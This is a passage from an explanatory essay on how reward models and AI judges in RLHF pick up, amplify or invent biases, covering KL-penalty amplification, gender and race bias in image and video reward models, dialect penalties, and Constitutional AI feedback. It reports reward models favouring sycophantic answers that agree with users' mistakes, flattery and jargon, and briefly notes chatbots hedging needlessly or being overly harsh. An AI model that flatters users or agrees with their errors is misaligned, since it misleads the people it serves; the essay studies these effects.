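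The agreement figures for reward models are lower than the one from St George's, but disagreement among raters limits how high they can go. In one test, Ouyang and colleagues split their raters into five groups and trained reward models on four of them. The models predicted 69.6 per cent of the fifth group's choices, compared with 72.4 per cent for the groups in their training data. Guessing gets 50 per cent on a choice between two outputs, and the raters agreed with each other only 72.6 per cent of the time. If the raters are interchangeable, even a perfect model of them could score only about 73 per cent if they split evenly on some pairs and are unanimous on the rest, or about 84 per cent if they disagree equally on every pair.

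The test also has the same weakness as at St George's, because a model that shares the raters' bias will agree with them more often than one that doesn't. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) calls it "perilous" to evaluate a trained model with the same raters, since success shows only that the model fits their judgments, which may miss what matters.

### Written guidelines, and text instead of people

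Franglen had to work out the selectors' standards by studying their choices, whereas developers usually write theirs down first. Ouyang and colleagues gave their raters detailed instructions and answered questions in a shared chat room. Clear instructions can reduce noise in the ratings. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) revised its instructions after pilot runs, and the share of cases in which all three raters agreed on whether an answer was correct rose from 61 to 75 per cent.

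Instructions can also give every rater the same bias. InstructGPT sometimes hedged on questions with plain answers, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this was partly because they had told raters to reward humility about what one knows. The model therefore also copies the people who write the guidelines. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they trained it towards their own preferences as well as those of the raters, who were mostly English speakers in the United States or South-East Asia.

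Raters also judge text rather than people, so nobody loses an interview when they reject an output. The irrelevant trait that influences them might be an output's length, or its agreement with something the user has said. Any harm falls on users who get worse answers, or on people the answers describe. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) found that reward models can favour stereotyped statements. The Commission for Racial Equality could count the victims at St George's from a list of rejected applicants, but someone investigating a reward model has no such list.

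### Many raters, one score

Ouyang and colleagues had only one rater judge most comparisons, to save money. They pooled the raters' choices, and the reward model had to give each output one score for everyone. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the model's inputs, including who the rater is, what the rater was asked to look for, and passing lapses of judgment.

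Suppose one rater in five always picks the output with an irrelevant trait, and the other four choose at random between equally good outputs. Together, the raters then pick the output with the trait in 20 + 40 = 60 per cent of comparisons, and the fitted reward gap is 0.405. The gap would be the same if every rater picked that output 60 per cent of the time, so the pooled data can't distinguish a prejudiced minority from a slight preference shared by all raters.

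The choices also don't record how much a rater cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions and learns from its users' feedback. Most of the users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal award for low-income students. If 80 per cent of users lose 1 point of benefit from seeing the information and 20 per cent gain 20 points, showing it helps by 3.2 points on average. But raters drawn from these users choose the answer without it four times out of five, so the reward model scores that answer higher by ln 4, or about 1.39.

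With only two outputs, the majority's choice gets the higher reward, but with three or more, it may not get the highest. Suppose 60 per cent of raters rank three outputs A, B, C, from best to worst, and 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. If raters compare each pair equally often, the results are as follows.

| Output | Average share of comparisons won | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1.24 |
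| B | 70% | 1.55 |
| C | 20% | 0 |

B gets the highest reward, although most raters prefer A to either of the others. The fitted rewards imply that 58 per cent of raters would choose B over A, but only 40 per cent would. B does well because everyone prefers it to C. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that the fitted rewards rank outputs by their average share of wins. This is the order given by the *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each candidate by its position on every voter's ballot.

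Without C, A would be ahead of B by 0.405, so the order can depend on which other outputs the developers included. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that an election has a fixed list of candidates, but a language model can write an enormous range of outputs. Raters could also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 60 per cent pretended to like B least, B's share of wins would fall to 40 per cent and A would come first.

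The proof assumes unlimited data and a model flexible enough to give any output any reward. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) also cites a result that the method does match the majority on each pair when only one rater judges that pair. The majority is then just that rater's choice, so the result offers limited reassurance.

A program fitted to numerical grades by least squares has less of this problem, because it learns the average grade, which a strong objection lowers more than a mild one. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank outputs by their average grade using only raters' choices between them. Reward models get this ranking right when raters' disagreement follows the same pattern for every output, as ordinary noise might. They get it wrong in cases like the Pell Grant, where one output matters far more to some people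 than to others.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes the fitted score as the preferences of a "mythical" user who best explains everyone's choices. It proves that a model trained to please this user can leave real users much worse off on average than the best available model would. The best model's average benefit to users can exceed the trained model's by a factor that grows exponentially with how decisively people choose. These are worst-case results, so they don't show how large the loss usually is.

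Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested pooling on a real dataset. Raters had judged half the comparisons by which output was more helpful and half by which was less harmful, and the reward model's input didn't include which criterion a rater had used. The researchers then tested reward models on prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the harmlessness half scored the harmful answer higher for 3.7 per cent of these prompts, one trained only on the helpfulness half did so for 52.4 per cent, and one trained on both did so for 25.1 per cent. The harmlessness model, however, was no better than chance at recognizing helpful answers to ordinary prompts. The model trained on both halves compromised between the two criteria, although the raters' instructions for each half had covered only one.

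### A network with leanings of its own

Franglen wrote every rule in his program, but developers usually build a reward model from a language model that has already been trained on other text. Some of the reward model's preferences may therefore come from that text and not from the raters.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten reward models built on two families of language model, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. The reward models scored single words as answers to 54 versions of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Gemma-based models gave relatively higher rewards to words about relationships, such as "love", while Llama-based models favoured words about individual achievement and freedom. An earlier study by some of the same researchers had found this contrast even between a Gemma-based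 and a Llama-based model that one developer had trained on the same preference data.

To rule out other causes, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models with identical data and settings. The difference between the two families narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped shrinking. In further runs with different amounts of data, overcoming most of the difference took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. A third family, Qwen, still differed from the other two after that many comparisons. One-word answers are an artificial test, but the experiment shows that two developers could copy the same raters equally carefully and still get different scores.

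### What training does to a small preference

Take two equally good outputs, one of which has an irrelevant trait that raters choose 60 per cent of the time. The reward model has learned the gap of 0.405 exactly. Before training, the writing model produces the output with the trait with probability q, and training changes this to p. The usual method maximizes the average reward minus a penalty for change:

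p × gap − β × [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))]

The expression in square brackets, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities have moved, and β sets the price of moving them. At the maximum, the slope with respect to p is zero:

gap = β × [ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(q/(1 − q))]

Rearranging gives the rule for the odds:

new odds = old odds × e^(gap/β)

In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) derive the same rule for any number of outputs. If the two outputs start out equally likely, the raters' 60 per cent has the following effect.

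| β | New odds in favour of the trait | Outputs with the trait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
| 0.1 | 58 to 1 | 98.3% |
| 0.05 | 3,325 to 1 | 99.97% |

The model matches its raters only when β is 1. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.1, an 80 per cent preference would become 99.9999 per cent. If a 60 per cent preference came from one rater in five, that rater's habit would determine nearly every output.

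A selection program can also exaggerate a preference. In the earlier example, a cut-off turned a slight preference for men into interviews for men only. But that program could only rank the applicants it was given, and another school could still interview the women it rejected. Training a language model with a reward model changes the outputs themselves, so users rarely see a version without the preferred trait. If the trait is something like length, the model can also write longer outputs than any the raters compared.

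Developers can also use a reward model as a true selection program, by having a language model write several outputs and showing the user only the one with the highest reward. If the reward model favours a trait that half of the possible outputs have, and the outputs are otherwise equal, the chosen output lacks the trait only when every candidate does. With four candidates, the chosen output has the trait 94 per cent of the time, even if the trait raises the reward only slightly.

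Shapira and colleagues tested this method on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. For questions to which the user had suggested a wrong answer, they generated 64 outputs that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing outputs a higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts. Choosing from more candidates made the selected output more likely to agree with the user on those prompts, and less likely to on the others.

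The figure of 58 to 1 assumes that there are only two outputs, that they are equally good and equally likely at the start, and that training continues until it reaches the exact optimum. Real outputs usually differ in quality, which can easily outweigh a gap of 0.405, so the trait decides the result only when they are close. Suppose the worse of two outputs has the trait, and raters would prefer the better one 80 per cent of the time if neither had it. If the effects add, the better output is still ahead by 1.386 − 0.405 = 0.981, and with β at 0.1 training would favour it by about 18,000 to 1.

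Starting odds are also rarely even. When Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of responses from a small Llama model, it typically gave one a far higher probability than the other. If the trait starts out in 1 per cent of responses, the same training raises its share to about 37 per cent, a large increase that still leaves it in the minority. Developers can also stop training early, though Xiao and colleagues point out that this only halts the model on its way to the same lopsided target. Fitted rewards are often inaccurate as well, and they suggest that β may then partly correct the rewards' scale, which would make the true amplification smaller than the formula implies.

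Some amplification is useful. In the data that Slocum and colleagues used, raters disagreed on 37 per cent of comparisons, and much of that disagreement was probably random error. If 60 per cent of raters choose an answer because it is correct and the rest have misread it, a model that gives that answer 98 per cent of the time is better than its raters, just as an average of sixteen readers is better than one. But the formula amplifies a 60 per cent preference for an irrelevant trait by the same amount.

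## Do reward models reproduce their raters' biases?

Some reward models reproduce their raters' biases, but a reward model can also be biased when its raters weren't. Suppose a reward model gives higher scores to outputs with an irrelevant trait. The bias is *inherited* if the raters' choices favoured the trait and the model learned to favour it by the same amount. It is *exaggerated* if the model favours the trait more than the raters did, and *pretrained* if the underlying network favoured it before it was trained on any preference data.

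For instance, if raters chose the output with the trait in 60 per cent of comparisons between equally good outputs, a reward model that copied them accurately would score that output 0.405 higher. A gap of 1 would exaggerate their preference, because it predicts that they will choose the output with the trait 73 per cent of the time. If the network already had a gap of 0.405 before preference training, the raters may have added nothing to it.

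To tell these explanations apart, researchers need the raters' own choices and the network's scores before and after preference training. Better still, they can train the same network on different labels, or different networks on the same labels, and compare the results. Studies that measure only the finished reward model can show that it is biased, but not where the bias came from.

### From image preferences to videos

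*From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest attempt to trace a bias from raters to finished outputs. It studies reward models for images, which score how well a picture suits a caption. Developers tune AI video generators using these models' scores for individual frames.

In two public datasets, HPDv2 and Pick-a-Pic, raters compared pairs of images. Cai and colleagues selected pairs with a man in one image and a woman in the other, for activities such as baking and fishing. Raters preferred men in 18 of the 26 activities that had enough of these pairs in HPDv2, and women in 11 of the 18 that had enough in Pick-a-Pic.

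These counts are fairly weak evidence about the raters. A fair coin tossed 26 times would give a split at least as uneven as 18 to 8 about 8 per cent of the time. Tossed 18 times, it would give a split at least as uneven as 11 to 7 about 48 per cent of the time, so the Pick-a-Pic result is compatible with no overall preference. The counts also don't show how strong the preference was for each activity. If a caption asked for a man, a rater who chose the picture of a man was only following the caption.

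Cai and colleagues then tested the reward models. Three of them started from CLIP, a network that matches images with captions and has had no preference training. Developers had trained HPSv2.0 on HPDv2, PickScore on Pick-a-Pic, and HPSv2.1 on a newer, unreleased dataset. The researchers generated 100 images of men and 100 of women for every combination of 42 activities and seven ethnic groups. Each model scored the images against a caption that mentioned only a "person". This is close to a swap test, although two generated images always differ in more than gender.

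The gender gap is the average score for men minus the average score for women, in standard deviations. CLIP had a gap of −0.07, so it scored women slightly higher. HPSv2.0 had a gap of +0.60 and scored men higher in all seven ethnic groups. Since CLIP did not score men higher, HPSv2.0 must have acquired this bias during training on HPDv2. The raters for that dataset had also tended to prefer men, so the bias seems to have come from them.

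Cai and colleagues write that reward models amplify the biases in their data, but we can't tell from these figures whether HPSv2.0 amplified this one. They counted the activities in which raters preferred men, 18 out of 26, and measured the reward model's preference in standard deviations. The count doesn't show how strong the raters' preference was in each activity, so it can't be compared with the reward model's +0.60.

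The evidence of inheritance is weaker for PickScore. Its raters favoured women, and so did PickScore, at −0.12. But CLIP was already at −0.07, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant. The same is true of HPSv2.1, at −0.10. Either model could have got its slight preference for women from CLIP.

### What the reward models did to the videos

Cai and colleagues then tuned the same video generator separately on each reward model and prompted each version for videos of people without mentioning their gender. Three AI vision models classified the people's gender and ethnicity by majority vote. In a check of 400 videos, these classifications correlated with human judgments at 0.89 for gender and 0.73 for ethnicity.

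The table also includes two reward models the team trained on its own labels. The last column converts the team's measure, men minus women as a share of the total, into the percentage of videos showing a man.

| Reward model used for tuning | Preference in its training data | Score gap, men minus women | Videos showing a man |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 90% |
| HPSv2.0 | Men, in 18 of 26 activities | +0.60 | 96% |
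| HPSv2.1 | Not released | −0.10 | 61% |
| PickScore | Women, in 11 of 18 activities | −0.12 | 69% |
| Trained to prefer men | Men, in every man–woman pair | +1.53 | 98% |
| Trained to prefer women | Women, in every man–woman pair | −0.74 | 65% |

The last two rows are the best causal evidence in the study. The team made 2.94 million comparisons by pairing images of men and women of the same ethnicity doing the same thing. The man always won in one copy of the dataset, and the woman always won in the other. Both copies also included about 540,000 comparisons of images without faces. The reward models trained on the two copies started from the same network and saw the same images, so the labels must account for the difference between the models and for the gap between 98 and 65 per cent in the videos.

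This shows that a reward model can pass bias from one-sided labels to a generator. It doesn't show how much bias passes through in ordinary use, because the researchers wrote the labels themselves and made them unanimous, while real raters are less consistent.

Compared with CLIP, one model moved 1.60 standard deviations towards men, while the other, with exactly opposite labels, moved only 0.67 towards women. Something besides the labels affected how far each model moved, even though the labels were unanimous.

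### Results that don't fit

A larger gender gap in a reward model's scores didn't always produce a larger shift in the videos, so the generator wasn't simply taking on the reward model's preferences. HPSv2.1's gap was about a seventh the size of that of the model trained to prefer women, but it moved the generator slightly further, to 61 per cent men instead of 65. PickScore also had a large effect, although its gender gap was barely distinguishable from CLIP's.

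One possible reason is that these reward models treat video frames differently from the still images used to measure the gap. Another is that converting scores to standard deviations hides their original scale, and a generator responds to the original scores. Tuning the same generator on CLIP alone would help, because any shift would then not come from preference data, but Cai and colleagues did not tune a generator on CLIP.

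Other developers made T2V-Turbo-V1 by tuning an existing generator, VideoCrafter-2, on three reward models, including HPSv2.1. The share of men rose from 88 to 92 per cent, although HPSv2.1 slightly favoured women and, when used alone, had sharply cut the share of men in a closely related generator. The other two reward models may have outweighed HPSv2.1, but Cai and colleagues did not measure their preferences.

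The second generator, InstructVideo, used HPSv2.0, which scored men much higher than women. The share of men in its output rose only from 74 to 76 per cent, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The change was in the same direction as the reward model's bias, but the large score gap had little effect.

The generators' output was also strongly skewed toward men before anyone applied a reward model. Their training videos showed slightly more women than men for the same activities, so the mix of men and women in those videos did not cause the skew. Cai and colleagues suspect it came from the image-generating networks on which developers had built the video generators. Someone who examined only a tuned generator could easily blame its raters for a skew that existed before tuning.

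### Race in image reward models

The results on race are even less consistent. White people were the largest group among the people raters preferred, at 43 per cent in HPDv2 and 40 per cent in Pick-a-Pic. These shares could be high just because White people appeared in more of the images.

HPSv2.0 scored White people lower than CLIP did, whereas a preference for them learned from HPDv2 should have raised their scores. Cai and colleagues converted the scores into shares that add up to 100 per cent across the seven ethnic groups, so equal treatment would give each group about 14 per cent. White people's share was 16 per cent with CLIP and 10 per cent with HPSv2.0.

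Cai and colleagues also report that tuning on HPSv2.0 or HPSv2.1 made White people less dominant in the videos when the prompt did not mention ethnicity. This improvement seems to be an artefact of their measure, which subtracts an equal share from each group's actual share. Their figures add up only if the equal share was a quarter when four groups appeared and a half when two did.

With it added back, White people appear in 89 per cent of the videos before tuning, 87 per cent after tuning on HPSv2.0, and 93 per cent after tuning on HPSv2.1. A few of the original videos showed Black or East Asian people, but none did after either round of tuning.

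Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, got nearly the opposite result for HPS, the family that includes HPSv2.0 and HPSv2.1. They used sets of matched images whose subjects differed mainly in race or gender, and ranked the scores within each set. Images of White people ranked highest and images of Asian people lowest, both with HPS and with ImageReward, another model trained on human preferences. The order was the same even when the caption described the person unflatteringly, for example as dishonest.

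The two studies used different images and captions. Cai and colleagues described people doing everyday activities, while Abdel Magid and colleagues mostly used character traits and occupations. A reward model's racial preference may vary with the kind of picture. If it does, passing a test on one kind doesn't show that the model is unbiased on another.

Abdel Magid and colleagues also used reward models to alter images. An image generator starts from random noise, and the team adjusted that noise in 100 small steps to raise the reward, leaving the generator unchanged. They began with noise that produced, for example, an image of a Black woman when the prompt specified only a photo of a doctor. They classified the results by their resemblance to photographs of real people who had stated their own race and gender.

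With HPS, 89 per cent of the images of non-White people changed into images that the team's method classified as White, compared with 76 per cent with ImageReward and 36 per cent with CLIP. Images of White people almost always stayed White. When the team adjusted the noise to lower the reward instead, non-White people mostly remained non-White, so disturbing the noise does not by itself explain the change.

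The same method made some images more sexual. With PickScore, the share of images that a classifier flagged as sexual or otherwise unsuitable rose by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. Anonymous users of a web app supplied PickScore's training data by choosing between images, so their tastes may well explain the increase. But the study didn't compare its results with those users' choices.

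Abdel Magid and colleagues list the training images and prompts, the raters' preferences, and the network's design and training as possible sources of bias, but they do not separate these sources. Comparing HPS with CLIP does not cleanly isolate the effect of preference training, even though HPS is CLIP with that training added, because the team weighted the HPS reward by 5 and the CLIP reward by 0.01, and the two produce scores on different scales. HPS may have changed more images partly because its reward counted for more after weighting.

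Another of their models, VQAScore, gives clearer evidence that a reward model can be biased without raters, because it has had no preference training. Its score is the probability that a question-answering network answers "yes" when asked whether an image shows what the caption describes. It ranked White people above Black people when the caption was positive, and below them when it was negative.

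The team also found that reward models tended to score women higher relative to men in jobs where women make up a larger share of American workers. This may be because raters prefer pictures that match what they are used to seeing, but the models could also have learned the pattern from ordinary captioned photographs.

### Whose opinions reward models match

Researchers have asked whether the rewards given by language reward models match some people's opinions more closely than others'. Elle gave seven public reward models survey questions paired with each possible answer, then converted the rewards into percentages, so that four answers with equal rewards would each count as 25 per cent. Elle then scored how closely these percentages matched the answers of people, including Americans from 60 demographic groups who had taken part in opinion surveys. A score of 1 means that the two sets of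 percentages are identical.

Scores varied more between reward models than between groups. Across all participants in PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with chatbots, the scores ranged from 0.73 for one reward model to 0.93 for another. Yet the models ranked the American survey groups similarly, with an average correlation of 0.67 between their rankings, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education.

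Rankings of income groups had a correlation of 0.91 between models, but the correlation was only 0.30 for rankings of ethnic groups and 0.05 for rankings by American citizenship. The study is therefore better evidence of a common pattern by income than by ethnicity.

Elle compared the reward models with survey respondents and PRISM participants, not with the people who labelled the training data, so these results don't show that any opinion came from the raters. The seven models came from several developers and had different preference data, and the developers of one of them, Starling, used AI feedback. The models' rankings could be similar because their raters happened to share the same views, or because the networks have something in common.

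It might even come from the method. Suppose one group splits 55 to 45 on a question with two answers, while another splits 90 to 10. A reward model that gives both answers the same score produces a 50-50 split, which is much closer to the first group even though the scores favor neither answer. Groups whose members mostly agree would then rank low for any reward model with fairly even scores. Elle found that people with more extreme political ideologies ranked lower than some other groups, which fits this explanation but would also fit a real difference in opinions.

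The seven models differed more on stereotypes. In one test, they scored a stereotyped statement about a person, a statement that contradicted the stereotype, and an irrelevant statement. UltraRM and LLM-Blender most often gave the stereotyped statement the highest score. Three others showed little preference even between sensible and irrelevant statements, which suggests they were too weak for the test to reveal much about their values. Elle ran the models in 2024, and current models are far more capable.

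In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire and colleagues (2025) compared reward models' scores for texts in African American Language with their scores for matching texts in the mainstream English associated with White Americans. The models often scored the texts in African American Language lower, and their accuracy in predicting human preferences was about 4 per cent lower on average for those texts. They also favoured replies in mainstream English when the user had written in African American Language.

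Like Collier's test at St George's, this comparison can show that there is a penalty but not what caused it. Raters may have marked the dialect down. But language models are also trained on far more mainstream English than African American Language before any rater is involved, and they may score less familiar writing less reliably.

### Preferences from the base model

The difference that Christian and colleagues found between Gemma and Llama reward models with identical training was already present in the language models they were built from. When the researchers compared the probabilities that the language models assigned to the same words as answers to the same questions, Gemma again favoured words about relationships, and Llama favoured words about achievement and freedom.

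The difference appeared both in versions trained to follow instructions and in earlier versions without that training. Instruction training often includes preference data, so raters had much less opportunity to influence the earlier versions.

Christian and colleagues then compared every size of Llama they tested with every size of Gemma, for a total of 21 pairs. In every pair, Llama favoured "Freedom" over "Love" more than Gemma did, and the difference was usually greater between larger models.

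As preference training brought the two model families closer, the Gemma reward model's scores rose for words such as "choice" and fell for "neighbors", while the Llama model's scores rose for "families" and fell for "decision". The final scores therefore reflected both the preference labels and the networks' earlier training. Two different preference datasets gave similar results, so the amount of data seemed to matter more than its source.

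Even a large amount of comparison data may not be enough to remove the difference between reward models built on different networks. Other researchers trained a Gemma and a Llama reward model on more than 630,000 comparisons, and the two still differed strikingly. Their method was designed to preserve each network's ability to write, and it may have preserved the network's preferences too.

The experiment doesn't show which family was closer to its raters, because the team had no measure of how the raters would have ranked love and freedom. The labels may not have determined how a reward model would rank the two words. Preference data consist mostly of longer answers to practical requests, so two reward models can rank nearly every pair in the data the same way and still score a one-word answer differently, as the small medical school's two sets of weights did with a new applicant. When the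 data allow several solutions, the base network helps determine which one training reaches.

In earlier work, Christian and some of the same colleagues found that the choice of starting network accounted for more than a quarter of the variation in how ten leading reward models ranked words.

### Lists, jargon and vague answers

Some preferences in reward models conflict with what people want. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied five features of AI-written answers: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user, and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite answers to add one feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible. They also had the original answers rewritten without adding the feature, so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both versions. Three people then judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the majority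 decided which answer was better.

Four reward models, two built on Gemma and two on Llama, disagreed with the human majority in 39.4 per cent of these evaluations. They disagreed more than 50 per cent of the time on jargon and vagueness, but only about 15 per cent of the time on lists. The models scored the answer with a list higher 89.5 per cent of the time, and people liked the lists about as much.

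The 39.4 per cent includes ordinary disagreement as well as bias. OpenAI's raters for InstructGPT disagreed with each other on about 27 per cent of comparisons, though on different tasks. In the flattery test, the reward models chose the flattering answer about as often as people did, but often for different questions, so they disagreed with people in about 41 per cent of cases. Two judges who each picked between the answers at random would disagree in 50 per cent of cases. A high rate of disagreement can therefore mean that a reward model is unreliable, without meaning that it chooses flattering answers more often than people do.

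To look for the source, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from Skywork, the preference data used to train all four reward models. When only one of the two answers used a list, the labels favoured that answer 65.5 per cent of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4 per cent. The training data therefore contained some evidence for both preferences.

The reward models' figure of 89.5 per cent counts only which answer scored higher, not by how much, so comparing it with the 65.5 per cent in the labels can't show whether the models exaggerated the preference for lists. If a reward model had learned the labels' preference exactly, it would score an answer with a list higher than an otherwise equal answer by ln(65.5/34.5), or about 0.64. The answer with the list would therefore win 100 per cent of such comparisons. For jargon, the gap would be only 0.18, with the same result.

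Counting wins can make a slight preference look absolute, just as the cut-off turned a slight preference for men into interviews for men only. The reward model may therefore not have exaggerated the raters' bias. A better test would compare the size of the reward gap with the raters' percentages. The preference could still do harm, because training on the rewards can amplify a small gap.

Exaggeration of people's preferences also can't explain the average result across the five features. On the rewritten pairs, a feature's presence had a correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' preferences and −0.12 with people's, so on average people slightly disliked what the models liked. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the features as nearly three times as predictive of the models' preferences as of people's, which is right about the size of the correlations but leaves out that their signs are opposite.

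Jargon plausibly served as a proxy for quality. Technical words may have appeared more often in the better-informed answers in the training data. Raters who wanted accurate answers would then have chosen more answers with jargon, and the reward model could have learned to reward the jargon itself. In the experiment, the content was roughly equal and the jargon stood out, so people no longer had that reason to choose it. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest something similar, noting that features in ordinary data occur alongside others that nobody has controlled. If so, the reward model has a bias that its raters never had, much as Amazon's models may have used words associated with women in place of information they lacked.

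The results for vagueness are harder to explain from the training labels. Vagueness correlated about equally with those labels and with the new human judgments, yet the reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time. The base networks may have contributed, but Bharadwaj and colleagues averaged their results over the four reward models and did not measure the networks before preference training.

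There is also some doubt about whose preferences the labels record. Bharadwaj and colleagues call the labels human, but Skywork combines several datasets collected in different ways, so its labels don't represent a single group of raters following the same instructions.

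## What changes when an AI model replaces the raters?

A developer can fit a reward model to choices made by another language model instead of by human raters. These choices are called *AI feedback*, and the model that makes them is called an *AI judge*. People still influence the choices. They wrote the text the judge was trained on and the principles it applies, and developers usually trust a judge because its choices match those of human raters.

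### How an AI judge produces labels

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues introduced the method in *Constitutional AI* (2022) at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They wanted to train a chatbot to avoid harmful answers without asking raters which answers were harmful.

1. The chatbot writes two answers to a prompt designed to provoke something harmful.
2. The judge receives the conversation, the two answers marked A and B, and one written principle from a list of 16, which a program picks at random. One principle asks for the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give.
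3. The judge's probabilities of answering "A" and "B" become the label.
4. The developers fit a reward model to these labels and train the chatbot on its scores, as they would with human raters' choices.

A human rater chooses either A or B, but an AI judge's label can be 70 per cent for A. The reward model is then trained towards a gap of ln(70/30), or about 0.85, between the scores for A and B. This gap reflects the judge's confidence instead of the split among raters. When Bai and colleagues had the judge write out its reasoning first, its probabilities were typically close to 0 or 100 per cent, and the chatbot learned to give more extreme answers. They therefore limited the probabilities to between 40 and 60 per cent, which capped how much the judge's preference could count, however confident it was. At 60 per cent the target gap is 0.405, the same as when six human raters in ten choose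 A.

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google compared AI feedback with human feedback. They tuned a small language model on each, and human evaluators compared the results with a version tuned on neither. Evaluators preferred the AI-feedback model's summaries to that version's 71 per cent of the time, and the human-feedback model's 73 per cent of the time. For helpful conversation, the figures were 63 and 64 per cent. Neither difference between AI and human feedback was statistically significant. In a test of harmful conversation, evaluators rated 88 per cent of the AI-feedback model's answers harmless, against 76 per cent for the human-feedback model. These are good results for AI feedback, though the evaluators may have shared some of the AI judge's biases.

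Anthropic still uses a version of the method. Its list of principles has grown into a long document, *Claude's Constitution* (2026). According to the announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, Claude uses the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses, which can be used to train later versions of Claude. Lambert describes how AI feedback has spread from preference labels to *rubrics*, lists of criteria that a judge uses to score an answer.

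### Where the human judgments remain

The judge's pretraining text is the least visible source of human judgments. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) gave nine language models without preference training the same reasoning problems in Standard American English and in African American Language, and calculated how each text would change the model's weights in training. The weight changes from the two versions of a problem differed more in direction than those from two unrelated documents in Standard American English. A judge built on such a model therefore processes the dialects differently before it receives any principle, though this difference isn't in itself a prejudice. The Gemma and Llama reward models also had different preferences because of their base networks.

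The judge may also have learned from human raters directly. Bai and colleagues mostly used a judge without preference training, but the one that wrote out its reasoning had been trained on raters' choices of the more helpful answer. They replaced human labels only for harm. Their reward model learned from 182,831 AI comparisons about harm and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, so people still supplied about 43 per cent of the data.

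Someone also has to choose the principles. Bai and colleagues describe their choice as ad hoc and recommend that a wider group redo it. They also rewrote principles to discourage overreaction after judging that some versions of the chatbot were too harsh, or ended answers by telling users they were valued and cared for. A principle that appeals to a wise and friendly person leaves the AI judge to interpret most of what that means, based only on what its training has associated with those words.

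Developers who use rubrics may train the judge itself to match human raters. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) trains one model to write the criteria and another to apply them, and rewards both for ranking answers as people did. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) also rewards a model for writing rubrics that rank the report people preferred first. Someone who read only the finished rubric would not see that the developers had selected its criteria for reproducing human choices. Franglen did something very similar when he adjusted his rules to match the panel's gradings.

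### Checking the judge against the people it replaces

St George's tested its program against the selectors before letting it replace them, and developers often do the same with an AI judge. Lee, Phatale and colleagues tried 11 ways of instructing their judge to compare summaries. Its agreement with human preferences ranged from 69.8 to 78.0 per cent, and they used the instructions with the highest agreement to produce the training labels. So human choices shaped the judge's labels even though it had never trained on those choices.

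The researchers considered the AI judge's 78 per cent agreement with human raters good because an earlier estimate put agreement among human raters at 73 to 77 per cent. But they had kept only pairs on which a human rater was highly confident, while the earlier estimate seems to cover the dataset without that filter. Confident choices are probably easier to predict, so the comparison makes the AI judge look better than it should. Its best scores were 69.1 per cent for helpfulness and 72.1 per cent for harmlessness.

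Franglen fitted his program at St George's to one panel, so it could copy that panel's peculiarities. But an AI judge that hasn't trained on a group of raters can't have copied their peculiarities, so any agreement with them must have another source. The judge and the raters may both favor an answer because it is better, or because of a shared prejudice common in the wider culture.

Agreement scores can fail to reveal serious damage to the labels. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, deliberately corrupted preference labels and trained reward models on them. Corrupting between a sixth and a third of the labels halved the reward signal, yet the usual accuracy score hardly changed. The human standard also depends on which raters are included. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgment of harm for nearly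 one prompt in five.

### People and AI judges on the same texts

The most direct comparison of human and AI bias is a study from Japan, *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (Orita, Ogawa and Kawahara, 2026). It used emails by learners of Japanese and versions that native speakers had rewritten with the same content. In the study, 1,536 native speakers each read one email and rated its writer on five-point scales, and six language models rated the same emails. The table shows how many points lower the learners scored with the human raters and with GPT-5.4. The last figure for GPT-5.4 was calculated from the reported difference between its status and solidarity gaps.

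| What the ratings measured | Human raters | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency, including clarity and precision | −1.11 | −0.95 |
| Status: intelligent, competent, educated | −0.57 | −0.62 |
| Solidarity: approachable, trustworthy, considerate | −0.49 | −0.22 |

All six models scored learners lower on all three measures, though mostly by less than people did. The lower fluency scores may be accurate, but it is much harder to defend rating someone as less intelligent or considerate for sending the same message in imperfect Japanese.

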